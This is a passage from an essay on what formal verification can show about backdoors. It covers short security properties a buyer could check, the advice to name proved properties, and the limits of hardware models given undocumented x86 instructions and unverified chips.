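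Both sides can be right about different software. Proofs that take little effort should spread quickly where one short rule fits many programs, such as "never misuse memory" or "never open a file outside this folder". Some rules against backdoors are just as short. "Nobody becomes administrator without the current password" would exclude the secret strings in the D-Link router and in sudo. A buyer could read that rule in a few seconds, though turning it into a theorem would take longer. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This is good advice for a buyer worried about backdoors, because a supplier who wanted to hide something could prove many true theorems and leave out the property that would fail.

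The hardware model will be harder to replace with short rules. People write it from the manufacturer's documentation, and a manufacturer would not document a backdoor. Böhme cites a researcher who systematically searched the instructions that x86 processors accept and found previously unknown ones. A theorem about every program on the documented processor does not cover a program that uses one of those instructions. The RISC-V model is public, but a buyer would still have to establish that a particular chip follows it, which involves the same difficulties as inspecting the H20.
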